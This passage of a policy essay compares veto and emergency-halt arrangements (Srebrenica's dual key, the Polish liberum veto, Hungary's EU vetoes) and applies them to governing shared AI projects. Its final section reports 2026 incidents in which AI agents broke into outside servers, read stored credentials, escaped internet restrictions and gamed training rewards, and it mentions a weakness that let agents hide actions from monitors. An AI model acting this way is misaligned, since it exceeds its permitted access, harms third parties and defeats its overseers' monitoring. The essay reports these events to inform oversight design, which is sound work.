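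The first two requests never reached Janvier or Akashi. UNPROFOR's chief of staff in Sarajevo, who was himself Dutch, thought they did not meet Janvier's rule that air power be used only as a last resort. Senior officers in Zagreb apparently agreed with him. On 9 July, an aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no request, which was technically true. The next day, a UN official briefed the Security Council without mentioning the requests, apparently because nobody in New York knew about them.

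These early refusals may have mattered a great deal. Serb documents and officials suggest that the attackers first meant to take only part of the safe area. They decided to take all of it when they met little resistance and concluded that UNPROFOR would not stop them.

The evening of 10 July was probably the last good chance to stop the advance. Janvier had warned the Serbs that he would call in aircraft if they attacked the blocking position, and NATO had night-capable aircraft that could be ready within an hour. He held back because it was dark and the bombs might hit the wrong people. The Dutch commander had also sent word that air support would not be useful just then, though he wanted it ready by six the next morning.

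By seven the next morning, the Dutch were in their bunkers expecting massive air strikes, while their superiors were waiting to hear that the Serbs had resumed the attack. Nobody has fully explained this misunderstanding. NATO aircraft had been in the air since six, but they had to return to Italy for fuel and could not be back until about two in the afternoon. The Serbs attacked again at around eleven. Akashi's approval took another 77 minutes, but a faster approval would probably have made little difference because the aircraft were away.

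At about 14:40, half an hour after a Serb flag went up at the southern end of the town, two aircraft each dropped one bomb on what the pilots thought were Serb vehicles. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees if the attacks continued. Akashi recalled that the Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, then phoned and asked him to stop the strikes, and that he agreed. A former air force officer quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Former defence minister did call off Srebrenica air strikes* (2015) remembered Voorhoeve ordering him to ring the UN and cancel the strikes. The Netherlands held neither key, but it had soldiers on the ground, and its objection was enough to stop the strikes. Serb forces then murdered up to 8,000 men and boys.

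Sources disagree about how often the Dutch asked for help. The UN report concludes that commanders turned down at least three requests and possibly five. The Irish Times' *Dutch still furious with ‘great powers’ about Srebrenica* reports ten requests in five days. Unrecorded telephone calls may explain some of the difference. The UN could not establish, for instance, whether the Dutch asked for air support on the morning of 10 July.

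According to the same article, NATO blamed the delays on a request submitted on the wrong form. The UN report mentions the form, missing information and a broken fax line as possible reasons for a delay of about 30 minutes on the last morning. None of these explains the earlier refusals, and when Zagreb finally approved air support, it signed the form it had received on 9 July. NIOD, the Dutch institute for war studies, completed a large official inquiry, but the subject remained contentious long afterwards. The Dutch cabinet later asked NIOD to examine newly available sources on air support, which it did in *De val van Srebrenica* (2016).

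### Why the UN held back

The UN's most obvious fear was reprisals. NATO had bombed Serb ammunition stores on 25 and 26 May 1995, and by the second afternoon Serb forces had captured or trapped more than 400 UN personnel. They handcuffed some to possible targets. Akashi told UNPROFOR that the safety of its people came before its mandate for the time being. The Serbs released the last hostages on 18 June, less than three weeks before they attacked Srebrenica.

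Annan gives three other reasons. UN officials thought air strikes would make the peacekeepers a party to the war without the Security Council's permission. They also feared that they could not stop the strikes once they had turned the key, and that fighting would interrupt aid deliveries, on which about 2.7 million people depended. A former UNPROFOR commander said the Serbs halted convoys whenever he called for air strikes, and that people died as a result.

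It was reasonable to give the UN a veto, because NATO's pilots flew home to Italy after an attack while the peacekeepers stayed within range of Serb guns. But the veto also gave the Serbs a way to protect themselves, because if taking hostages made the UN refuse air strikes, they could in effect control the UN's key. Rupert Smith, who commanded UNPROFOR in Bosnia in 1995, saw this. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, include his arguments for firmer action to end the cycle of escalation and retreat.

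### Was the dual key to blame?

Former decision-makers who met twenty years later agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). Smith also thought that governments had failed to connect the use of force to a political goal, and Voorhoeve thought that air power could have deterred the Serbs if NATO and the UN had threatened it systematically.

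The UN also had far too few troops. The Secretary-General had estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 more soldiers, but the Security Council authorised only 7,600, and the last of them arrived a year later. At Srebrenica, about 150 Dutch fighting troops faced 2,000 Serbs with tanks and artillery. This shortage was part of the reason air power mattered so much.

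The mandate was unclear as well. In August 1993, UN headquarters told UNPROFOR that it could use air power in self-defence, against bombardments of safe areas, against armed incursions and to keep convoys moving. But in May 1995, the Secretary-General reported that the resolution authorised force only in self-defence. A commander who wanted to refuse a request could therefore find good legal grounds.

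Many governments were reluctant too. In November 1994, UN officials asked the countries that supplied troops about stronger air action, and nine of the seventeen that spoke supported UNPROFOR's restraint. A Dutch television programme later alleged, according to The Irish Times, that the US had secretly decided to suspend air strikes on 28 May 1995 because of the hostages, after consulting France and Britain. Annan found no evidence that UN officials had promised the Serbs a halt to air strikes in return for the hostages, but this does not rule out a decision among governments.

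Events at Žepa, a nearby safe area, suggest that reluctance could prevent air strikes even without delays in the approvals. On 14 July, the Serbs announced their attack before beginning it. UN officials had proposed threatening air strikes if the Serbs kept advancing, but the proposal was not adopted, and Serb forces occupied the town eleven days after announcing the attack.

The dual key was probably a contributing cause rather than the main one. NATO did not refuse any of the requests from Srebrenica, so abolishing its key would not have helped. Abolishing the UN's key might have brought earlier strikes, but NATO also decides by consensus, and several of its members had soldiers in Bosnia whom the Serbs could take hostage.

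### Moving the UN key

After Srebrenica fell, ministers from sixteen countries met in London on 21 July. The British chairman announced that any attack on Goražde would meet a "substantial and decisive response", including air power, although Russia objected that the conclusions did not fully reflect its views. By 1 August, NATO had agreed on similar protection for Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać. It authorised air strikes for as long as NATO and UN commanders jointly considered them necessary.

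Akashi worried that this made air strikes almost automatic. Boutros-Ghali supported NATO's decision anyway and delegated the UN's authority to Janvier with immediate effect. Air strikes still required two keys, but a military commander could now turn the UN key without first asking Akashi or New York.

The UN had tried a smaller delegation during the Srebrenica attack. On 9 July, Akashi delegated his authority over close air support to Janvier, but two days later Janvier was again asking Akashi to approve it. Boutros-Ghali also offered to let Akashi authorise air strikes, and Akashi declined. Delegation helps only if the person given the authority is willing to use it and superiors do not quietly take it back.

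Shortly after eleven on the morning of 28 August, a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away, so his key had passed to Smith, who turned it at about eight that evening. Smith consulted NATO's southern commander but not his own superiors or the countries that had supplied his troops. UN headquarters learned of his decision six hours later.

Smith spent part of those nine hours reducing the danger to his own people. A group of peacekeepers was still crossing Serb-held territory, so he telephoned the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, to make sure they could leave. He did not mention the air strikes he was planning. He was also deliberately vague with the press about who had fired the mortar. UNPROFOR had already spent two months withdrawing troops from places where the Serbs might seize them.

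NATO began bombing at three in the morning on 30 August. The UN's new rapid reaction force, made up mainly of French and British troops, fired 600 artillery rounds. With one pause, the campaign lasted until 20 September and helped to lift the siege of Sarajevo.

Moving the key made the decision faster, but other conditions had changed too. The massacre had made governments more willing to fight, fewer peacekeepers were within reach of the Serbs, and the UN had heavy guns near Sarajevo. Croatia's army had also just inflicted a major defeat on Serb forces in Croatia. Without these changes, Smith might have refused to approve strikes even with the same authority.

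The two commanders agreed that the strikes would continue until both judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended. This gave each a reverse veto, since either could keep the bombing going by refusing to agree to a halt. A single frightened government could therefore not end the campaign as easily as the Netherlands had ended the air support at Srebrenica. The rule also gave the UN more reason for its old fear of losing control. UN headquarters worried that Janvier had set conditions for a halt that Mladić might refuse while NATO was bombing him, which could commit the UN to a much longer campaign.

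Delegation also requires someone to define the emergency in advance. After the London meeting, a senior UN official asked whether one shell landing in Goražde would count as an attack. A precise answer would have helped the commanders but might also have helped the Serbs. In 1993, an earlier Force Commander had warned that if the UN published its criteria, the warring parties could commit hostile acts just below the threshold.

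### Emergency halts and emergency action

Under the dual key, air attacks were slow to start but very quick to stop. On 11 July, it took most of the day to get two bombs dropped, and then a single telephone call prevented any more. This would have been a good arrangement if the main danger had been a reckless bombing campaign, but at Srebrenica the danger came from the Serb advance, which continued while the UN was deciding.

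The Bosnia case, like the Security Council's failures over Gaza, is therefore weak evidence against letting one member halt an AI training run, but much stronger evidence against requiring unanimous consent for urgent action.

Suppose that nine states share an AI project and that its unreleased model finds a flaw in the software that controls electricity grids. Criminals are already exploiting the flaw. The model could write a repair within hours, but using the model this way counts as deployment, which all nine states must approve. If each state takes ten days to respond on average, the earlier delay formula gives an expected wait of 28 days.

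The states could avoid this by delegating authority before any emergency. They might let a duty officer use the model for up to 72 hours to repair software already under attack, provided engineers test each repair before releasing it. This would be narrower than the thirty-day emergency order in the draft US–China treaty, since it would allow one task without changing the general rules.

Some states might still have good reasons to object. Other criminals can find the flaw by studying a published repair, so a country that needs a week to install it could be in more danger than before. The project could reduce this risk by giving the repair to every member's grid operators before publishing it, much as Smith got his peacekeepers out before the bombing. If a member saw signs that the model was hiding something in the repair, it should be able to stop the model immediately. Human engineers could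 then finish the work, though more slowly.

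## Vetoes used for leverage in the Polish parliament and the European Union

The UN had a serious reason to hold back NATO's aircraft in Bosnia, because its own soldiers might have died. Deputies in the old Polish parliament often used a veto without any such reason, and some did it for money.

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth (1569–1795), the nobles elected the king, who could not raise taxes or declare war without the consent of the parliament, the Sejm. The Sejm was supposed to meet for about six weeks every two years. From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy could end a session by announcing that he did not allow it to continue. Using this power, the liberum veto (Latin for "free veto"), normally also voided everything the session had already passed, because the session's acts formed a single whole.

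### From one protest to a paralysed parliament

A Lithuanian deputy, Władysław Siciński, set the precedent in March 1652, when he objected to extending a session beyond its time limit and walked out. According to the Polish magazine Teologia Polityczna, the chamber did not notice at first. After another deputy mentioned the objection, the speaker suspended the session, hoping Siciński would withdraw it, but nobody could find him. Nearly two days later, the speaker closed the session, which had passed nothing.

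Kalinowska (2025), in *The Sejm in the English Periodical Press (Newsbooks), 1641–1660*, describes how an English newspaper reported the consequences. The king did not get the money he needed for his war, talks with the Cossacks could not be concluded, and Moscow's ambassador could not deliver his message. The newspaper thought it a wonder that "ever anything is agreed on" under such a rule.

The Sejm had required unanimity long before Siciński, but as Czapliński explains in *Das Problem der Einstimmigkeit im polnischen Sejm im 17. Jahrhundert*, a small group could block a decision only if the majority quietly sympathised. Otherwise the majority went ahead anyway or persuaded the objectors to abstain. As late as 1655, one deputy shouted that anyone who cast a veto would not leave the chamber alive, and the others answered "Amen". This pressure weakened over the following years of war and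 civil conflict, and sessions failed more and more often.

| Period | Sejms that ended without result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1587–1648 | 9 of 56 | 16% |
| 1648–1696 | 17 of 44 | 39% |
| 1697–1733, under Augustus II | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| 1734–1763, under Augustus III | All but one | Nearly all |

The figures up to 1696 come from Czapliński, and Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, confirms that only the Sejm of 1736 succeeded under Augustus III. Single deputies did not cause all of the failures. By one count, the liberum veto broke up 32 of the 53 Sejms that failed between 1573 and 1763.

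Experienced nobles knew that majority voting would be quicker. They kept unanimity partly because each deputy spoke for his local assembly, much as an ambassador speaks for a state, and partly because they feared the king. He could have bought a majority with titles, pensions and cheap leases on royal land. The nobles trusted that the chamber would always contain a few honest men who would refuse.

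But the chamber would also contain a few dishonest deputies. It had about 190 deputies, and if each had an independent 1% chance of taking a bribe to break up a session, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 85%. Under the liberum veto, winning over one deputy was enough to defeat a bill, whereas majority rule would have required winning over about 95.

### Who paid for the vetoes

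Foreign governments paid for vetoes systematically. Kosińska's *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej* reports that Russia set aside about 20,000 roubles for bribery in years when the Sejm met, along with furs, jewels and other gifts. Russia worked through paid Polish agents, which helped hide its involvement. Prussia supplied money and political cover. From 1720, the two countries signed a series of treaties confirming their policy of keeping the Commonwealth weak and its constitution unchanged. France joined them in breaking up Sejms in 1729 because it hoped to put its own candidate on the Polish throne.

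The deputies who broke up sessions usually gave a pretext. In 1746, the dispute was over whether to bring in candles so that the Sejm could continue after dark. In later sessions it was over taxes, a customs duty or the choice of speaker.

Magnates, the richest landowners, also used the veto in their own quarrels. Perłakowski reports that Kazimierz Pac, a supporter of one powerful family, broke up a session in 1702 after he was passed over for court marshal. Even the Familia, a party that wanted to reform the Sejm, broke up the session of 1754 after it lost the king's favour.

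Foreign bribery did not always succeed in breaking up the Sejm. Russia failed in 1718, when the king and the nobles were united against it, and again in 1724, after the king had come to terms with the army commanders whose grievances Russia had exploited before. Bribery seems to have worked best when some powerful Poles also wanted the session to fail.

### Confederations and the end of the veto

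Nobles could avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league that decided by majority vote. When a deputy broke up the Sejm of 1696, the others revived it as a confederation almost at once. A Sejm could also meet as a confederation from the start, and then no single deputy could end it. This helped in a crisis, but armed nobles could also form confederations against the king, and Russia sponsored several.

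In 1764, the Familia restricted the veto while Russia's long-serving ambassador was ill and his colleague was new to the job. Catherine II of Russia then forced the Commonwealth to sign a treaty restoring the veto.

She supported the veto only as long as it was useful to her. In 1773, Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted the Sejm to approve their seizure of Polish territory, and their supporters set up a confederation so that nobody could veto it. When the deputy Tadeusz Reytan tried to stop them, Russia demanded that the others ignore him and threatened to abolish the state if they did not. Kosińska thinks this may have been the only time anyone tried to use the veto as its defenders had imagined, with one honest man resisting bribed or frightened colleagues.

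Another confederated Sejm abolished the veto in the Constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided up the whole country.

Historians disagree about how much the veto contributed to Poland's decline. Saylor Academy's *The Decline of Poland* argues that the main causes were a crown with too little revenue, ruinous wars, and the rise of strong military powers on every side. It notes that Polish parliaments had managed for almost 200 years before Siciński. On this view, the veto was largely a symptom of the power of the magnates, who controlled poorer nobles through patronage and used them to block laws. *The Curious evolution of the "liberum veto"*, a 2012 doctoral dissertation, traces the practice to nobles who used it against a king's plans for a stronger monarchy, before their opponents adopted it for selfish ends.

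These historians are right that Russia had other ways to control the Commonwealth, including soldiers. But the veto was partly why the crown was poor, since only the Sejm could approve the taxes for a larger army. And whenever the Poles restricted the veto, Russia needed threats or an invasion to get what it had previously bought for about 20,000 roubles. The veto made foreign domination much cheaper, though it probably did not cause it.

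### Hungary and the sanctions on Russia

Members of the European Union have used vetoes for leverage more openly. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, and the main sanctions on Russia expire unless all 27 agree to renew them. One government's refusal can therefore end them, just as one refusal ended the UN's aid mandate for Syria.

From 2014 until 2026, the EU renewed these sanctions every six months. One set restricts trade, finance and energy. The other freezes the assets of roughly 3,000 people and companies, according to 444's *Egy nappal a határidő lejárta előtt az EU még mindig nem tudott* (2026). Because the two sets have separate deadlines, each government had four chances a year to refuse renewal. If each government had an independent 1% chance of refusing at each deadline, the chance of at least one refusal in a year would be about 66%. With yearly renewals, it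 would be about 42%.

Hungary, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, used the deadlines to demand the removal of names from the list or money from the EU, according to Focus.ua's *Демарш в ЕС* (2026). But it never let the sanctions lapse, which would have ended its leverage. Hungary could also hold up aid to Ukraine, because changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimity too.

| Date | What Hungary held up | What it wanted | What it got |
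|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | A ban on Russian oil | An exemption for oil that arrives by pipeline, and no sanctions on the head of the Russian Orthodox Church | Both |
| December 2022 | An €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies | EU funds, according to critics | Approval of a €5.8 billion recovery plan, with conditions, and a freeze on €6.3 billion of other funds instead of €7.5 billion |
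| From May 2023 | Refunds to members that had given Ukraine weapons | Removal of a Hungarian bank from a Ukrainian blacklist | The removal, after which Hungary still blocked the refunds |
| December 2023 to February 2024 | €50 billion in aid to Ukraine | A yearly veto over the payments | A yearly debate without a veto |
| March 2025 | Renewal of the individual sanctions | Removal of several names | Removal of some of them |

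Some of these objections concerned the decision itself. Hungary has no coast and got most of its oil from Russia by pipeline, so an immediate ban would have hurt it more than most other members.

Removing names from the sanctions list is harder to defend. 444 reports that in August 2024 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, telephoned his Hungarian counterpart, Péter Szijjártó, for help in getting the sister of the Russian billionaire Alisher Usmanov off the list. Szijjártó promised to help, and the EU removed her seven months later. 444 does not report any payment, but the method resembled Russia's in eighteenth-century Poland, since Russia needed only one cooperative member.

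### The release of €10.2 billion

Hungary's most disputed gain came in December 2023. The EU had frozen large sums meant for Hungary because of concerns about its courts and corruption. On 13 December, the European Commission, which manages the EU's budget, decided that Hungary could claim about €10.2 billion. The next day, EU leaders met to decide on membership talks with Ukraine and the €50 billion in aid. Orbán had threatened to veto both.

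The Commission said it released the money because Hungary had passed a judicial reform in May. The reform strengthened an independent council of judges, limited political influence over the supreme court, and stopped public authorities from challenging final judgments in the Constitutional Court. The Commission argued that EU law required the release because Hungary had met the condition for this money, and it denied any link with the summit. About €21 billion stayed frozen.

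Critics, including most of the larger groups in the European Parliament, thought the Commission was paying Orbán to drop his vetoes. The timing supported them, and one of Orbán's closest advisers had just suggested that Hungary might accept the aid to Ukraine if it got its own EU money. The Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024, arguing that Hungary had not carried out all the required reforms. In February 2026, an advocate general, who gives the EU's Court of Justice a non-binding opinion before it rules, recommended that the court annul the Commission's decision.

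At the summit, Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks, and then vetoed the €50 billion in aid. If the EU released some of the frozen funds as a bribe, it got only one of the two decisions it wanted. Orbán agreed to the aid seven weeks later without getting the rest of the funds.

This evidence does not establish the Commission's motives, because Hungary had passed a real reform months before the summit. Freezing the money was also leverage, but its purpose, like that of the European threat to restore sanctions on Iran, was to make a state keep its commitments. Still, any payment to a veto holder just before a vote will look like a bribe, even if it is lawful and overdue.

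### New objectors in 2026

Orbán lost the Hungarian election in April 2026. In June, EU leaders agreed for the first time to renew the economic sanctions for twelve months, until 31 July 2027. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) explains that the six-month cycle had given critical governments an opportunity for blackmail, and that the new Hungarian government made the change possible.

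Other governments soon took Hungary's place. ntv reports that Bulgaria was blocking the next package of sanctions. In September, Slovakia alone refused to extend the renewal period for the individual sanctions from six months to a year, according to Világgazdaság's *Fico nem a levegőbe beszélt, átvette Orbán Viktortól a stafétát* (2026). It also wanted the EU to stop sanctioning Usmanov and another Russian billionaire, Mikhail Fridman. France suggested removing only Usmanov, which annoyed some members that opposed any removals. On 14 September, the day before these sanctions were due to lapse, EU ambassadors still had no agreement.

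Hungary may not have stopped using its veto either. RT's *Орбан* (2026) quotes Orbán as saying in July that Hungary had to veto the EU's 21st sanctions package to protect its oil and gas supplies, though RT is a Russian state outlet and a weak source for this. In any case, governments can still gain by holding out, even after one of them was replaced.

### Ways round a veto

EU governments have three main ways to act without a member's support. The mildest is constructive abstention, in which a government that abstains from a foreign policy decision need not apply it but must not obstruct it. Cyprus abstained this way in 2008, when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo, and Hungary did so in October 2022, when the EU set up a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers. Abstention works when a government merely dislikes a decision, but a government that wants something in return for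 its vote has no reason to abstain.

Enhanced cooperation lets at least nine EU members go ahead without the rest. A group used it in 2011 to begin creating a shared patent after Spain and Italy objected to the language rules. It cannot overcome a veto on sanctions, because all members must first approve its use in foreign policy.

In December 2025, EU leaders chose enhanced cooperation for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which let Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic avoid any of the cost. But the plan also needed a change to the EU's budget rules, which all 27 members had to approve. In February 2026, Hungary held up the loan by blocking that change, and demanded that Ukraine restore the flow of Russian oil through the Druzhba pipeline.

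The most controversial way to avoid a veto is to find a different legal basis. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of it held at Euroclear, a Belgian financial company. The freeze was part of the economic sanctions, which had to be renewed unanimously every six months, so one government could have ended it. On 12 December 2025, EU governments adopted a separate freeze under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority, meaning 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the measure but were outvoted, and the assets now stay frozen without regular renewal votes.

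Article 122 allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when essential goods are in short supply. Critics argue that freezing a foreign central bank's reserves is foreign policy, which requires unanimity under the treaties, and that governments cannot avoid this requirement by citing a different article. They also object that the European Parliament has no vote under Article 122, and that an emergency power is a poor basis for a freeze that could last for years.

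Supporters reply that returning €210 billion to Russia during the war would seriously damage the European economy, and that the EU had already used Article 122 for emergency energy measures in 2022. The economic danger seems real, but nearly every important foreign policy decision has economic effects, so a broad reading of the article would leave few of them subject to a veto.

Members of an AI project could face the same temptation. If enlarging a training run required every member's consent but maintaining the computers required only a majority, the majority might describe new chips as maintenance. This would bypass the veto of a member that was holding out for money, but also that of a member that had found a real danger.

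### What an objection cost

In both systems, those who used the veto lost little because most of the harm fell on others. A Polish deputy with a powerful patron lost little by ending a session, while the king lost his taxes. Hungary lost more, since it annoyed governments whose help it needed on other matters, but it faced no formal penalty for using its veto. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of its basic values, but all the other members must first agree that the breach exists, so a single ally can protect the offender.

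To use the veto, a Polish deputy only had to say that he did not allow the session to continue, and an EU government can vote against sanctions without explaining why. For the few EU foreign policy decisions that need only a qualified majority, a government can prevent a vote only for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". Extending this requirement to sanctions might embarrass a government that wanted a billionaire off the sanctions list, but it would probably not stop one that was willing to invent a reason, as the Polish deputies did.

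The two vetoes differed most in how far the other members could proceed without the objector. A liberum veto stopped all the Sejm's business, often for two years, unless the nobles formed a confederation. A Hungarian veto stopped one measure, and the other members could often reach the same goal by a slower or more expensive route, which limited what Hungary could demand. In December 2022, the other 26 governments prepared to lend Ukraine the €18 billion without Hungary, and Hungary dropped its veto within days.

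Under the pure stop-and-proceed rule, an AI project would be closer to the Sejm, because the other members could not scale up without the objector. Every new training run would raise the hold-up problem again. A rival outside the project would need to win over only one member to stop it, and that member could offer a more plausible pretext than the objection to candles in the Sejm.

Besides keeping each halt narrow, the members could charge the objector for part of the cost of the idle computers. This would discourage frivolous halts, but it might also keep a poor state from reporting a real danger.

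### Protection for small members

The main argument for a veto is that it prevents large members from overruling small ones on vital interests. Hungary has about 2% of the EU's population. Under qualified majority voting, Hungary and Slovakia could not block a decision by themselves, because blocking normally takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population.

Unanimity at first provided this kind of protection reasonably well in Poland. According to ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*, until the mid-seventeenth century it let individual deputies make the majority reconsider and take account of an overlooked district. At that time, an objector usually had to persuade others that he had a point, and could not simply end the session and leave.

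A small country can sometimes get the same protection without a veto. In late 2025, the Commission and several governments wanted to use the frozen Russian assets to fund a loan to Ukraine. Belgium, where Euroclear is based, objected because it feared having to repay Russia if a court ruled against the plan. The others could probably have outvoted Belgium, but they chose to borrow the €90 billion instead. But Belgium had a strong case and many sympathisers, and a less popular government might have been outvoted.

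A small state in an AI project would have even more reason to want a veto. The EU could meet Hungary's concern about oil by exempting Hungary from the ban, but no exemption would protect a state that feared a dangerous model. That state could refuse to take part in the training run and still suffer if the model caused a catastrophe.

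## How AI developers halted and restarted work in 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests used agents, which are models that act on a computer without a person directing each step. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the tests. They were looking for material that would help them finish their tasks.

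OpenAI then halted some of its work, and so did Anthropic, which found similar incidents of its own. OpenAI stopped again in September. Each company decided alone, but the halts give a rough idea of how fast a group of states would have to act and how much work a restart takes.

### Three halts

Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The table relies mainly on the companies' own accounts: OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For September, the table draws on Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor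 mai avansate modele AI*, which summarise another OpenAI report.

| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, July and August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, the first in April | An agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot on 20 September |
| Detection | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | About three months after the first incident, in a review that began on 23 July | Alert after about 15 minutes |
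| First stop | Five and a half hours after the alert | Some time after 23 July | About two and a half hours after a person saw the alert |
| Scope | The tests and the main model involved, then two weeks of RL on models meant for release (announced on 18 August), and the largest planned RL run for longer | External cyber tests of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk RL for several weeks | The affected run, then all training, testing and tool use by the most capable models |
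| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Restart condition | New security and monitoring requirements | New monitoring software, stronger isolation and stricter practices for outside testers | Proof that the gap was closed, and more attempts to break the defences |
| Latest known status | Largest run restarted on 28 August, some smaller runs still on hold on 1 September | Cyber tests and most RL running again by 31 August, some high-risk RL still paused | Training resumed on 1 October, but not of the affected model |

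Neither company needed a government's permission to stop or restart. In August, OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### How long it took to notice and to stop

In July, OpenAI took much longer to notice the problem than to stop it. The agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face early on 11 July, and more than eight days passed before OpenAI's security software raised the alert that led to the halt. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. Even that delay was harmful, because in the meantime agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security software.

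OpenAI had earlier chances to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents misusing an internal system, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, staff took the system offline and made repairs. They resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

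The on-call team in June had the evidence and could have recommended a halt, so a right to halt would have helped only if someone else had read that evidence differently. This is a decent argument for giving several states their own staff in the control room, though a weaker one if those staff would defer to the host's engineers.

Other incidents took even longer to discover. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government after another 30 days.

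In September, the order was reversed. The alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the review began.

OpenAI had announced a rule for such cases a month earlier. If its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, three teams get an urgent message, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a small example of an asymmetric rule, because the teams should stop the activity if they are in doubt. If the rule applied on 20 September, the stop was about two hours late. OpenAI later found that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some similar cases,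 which may explain part of the delay.

A multilateral project would need representatives on call at the data centre, with authority to act before contacting their governments. Suppose nine states each have one, and each representative takes two and a half hours on average to decide on a stop. By the earlier delay formula, the first would decide after about 17 minutes, the fifth after nearly two hours and the last after about seven hours. Letting any one of them halt the run would therefore be faster than OpenAI was in September, but waiting for a majority would save much less time. A pause that one government could veto, as the US–China draft seems to allow, might not last long enough to matter.

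### Stopping only part of the work

Most of these halts were narrow. During the August pause, smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Narrow halts disrupt less work, which probably makes companies more willing to use them.

Some stops cause very little delay. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. It returned to a copy saved before the problem began and lost three days of training. This supports the argument that a wrong stop is easy to repair, at least when it is short.

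But a narrow halt works only if the people ordering it know everything that has to stop. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack had stopped. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had missed this version even though it controlled the machines and wanted the models off. A foreign government that ordered a halt in someone else's data centre would need a complete list of the project's models, and inspectors to check that list.

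The September halt was much broader. OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then extended the pause to the rest of its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the extension came hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

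### Who judged whether it was safe to restart

The companies set their own conditions for restarting and decided when they had met them. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. Twenty-three days later, an agent got past the improved controls. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were insufficient.

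OpenAI had written a safety case, as Hastings-Woodhouse would require before a restart. It was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, but the model could reach the internet. A board of nine states might have approved the same document unless one of them had insisted on testing the first assumption.

Before the October restart, OpenAI did more testing of this kind by having teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. These tests are better evidence than a written assumption, but OpenAI was testing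 its own systems.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The restart may well have been safe, but outsiders could not confirm this. In a shared project, the states that do not host the data centre would be in the same position unless the rules let them run their own tests before voting.

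A restart also involves many separate decisions. OpenAI went through its research workloads one at a time and moved safety research to the new systems first. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and put each of those back only after fixing it.

If nine states had to unanimously approve every workload, the false-alarm rate in the earlier example would keep 37 out of 100 safe workloads switched off. It would be better for the states to vote once on the requirements and let inspectors apply them, with a right of appeal. The delay from that vote might be tolerable. OpenAI's largest run restarted 39 days after the company linked the attack to its agents, and collecting nine approvals takes an average of 28 days in the earlier example. Members could use most of those days to study the evidence while engineers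 made repairs. In an 11-day pause like the one in September, however, the vote would take longer than the repairs.

### Would a formal pause protocol have helped?

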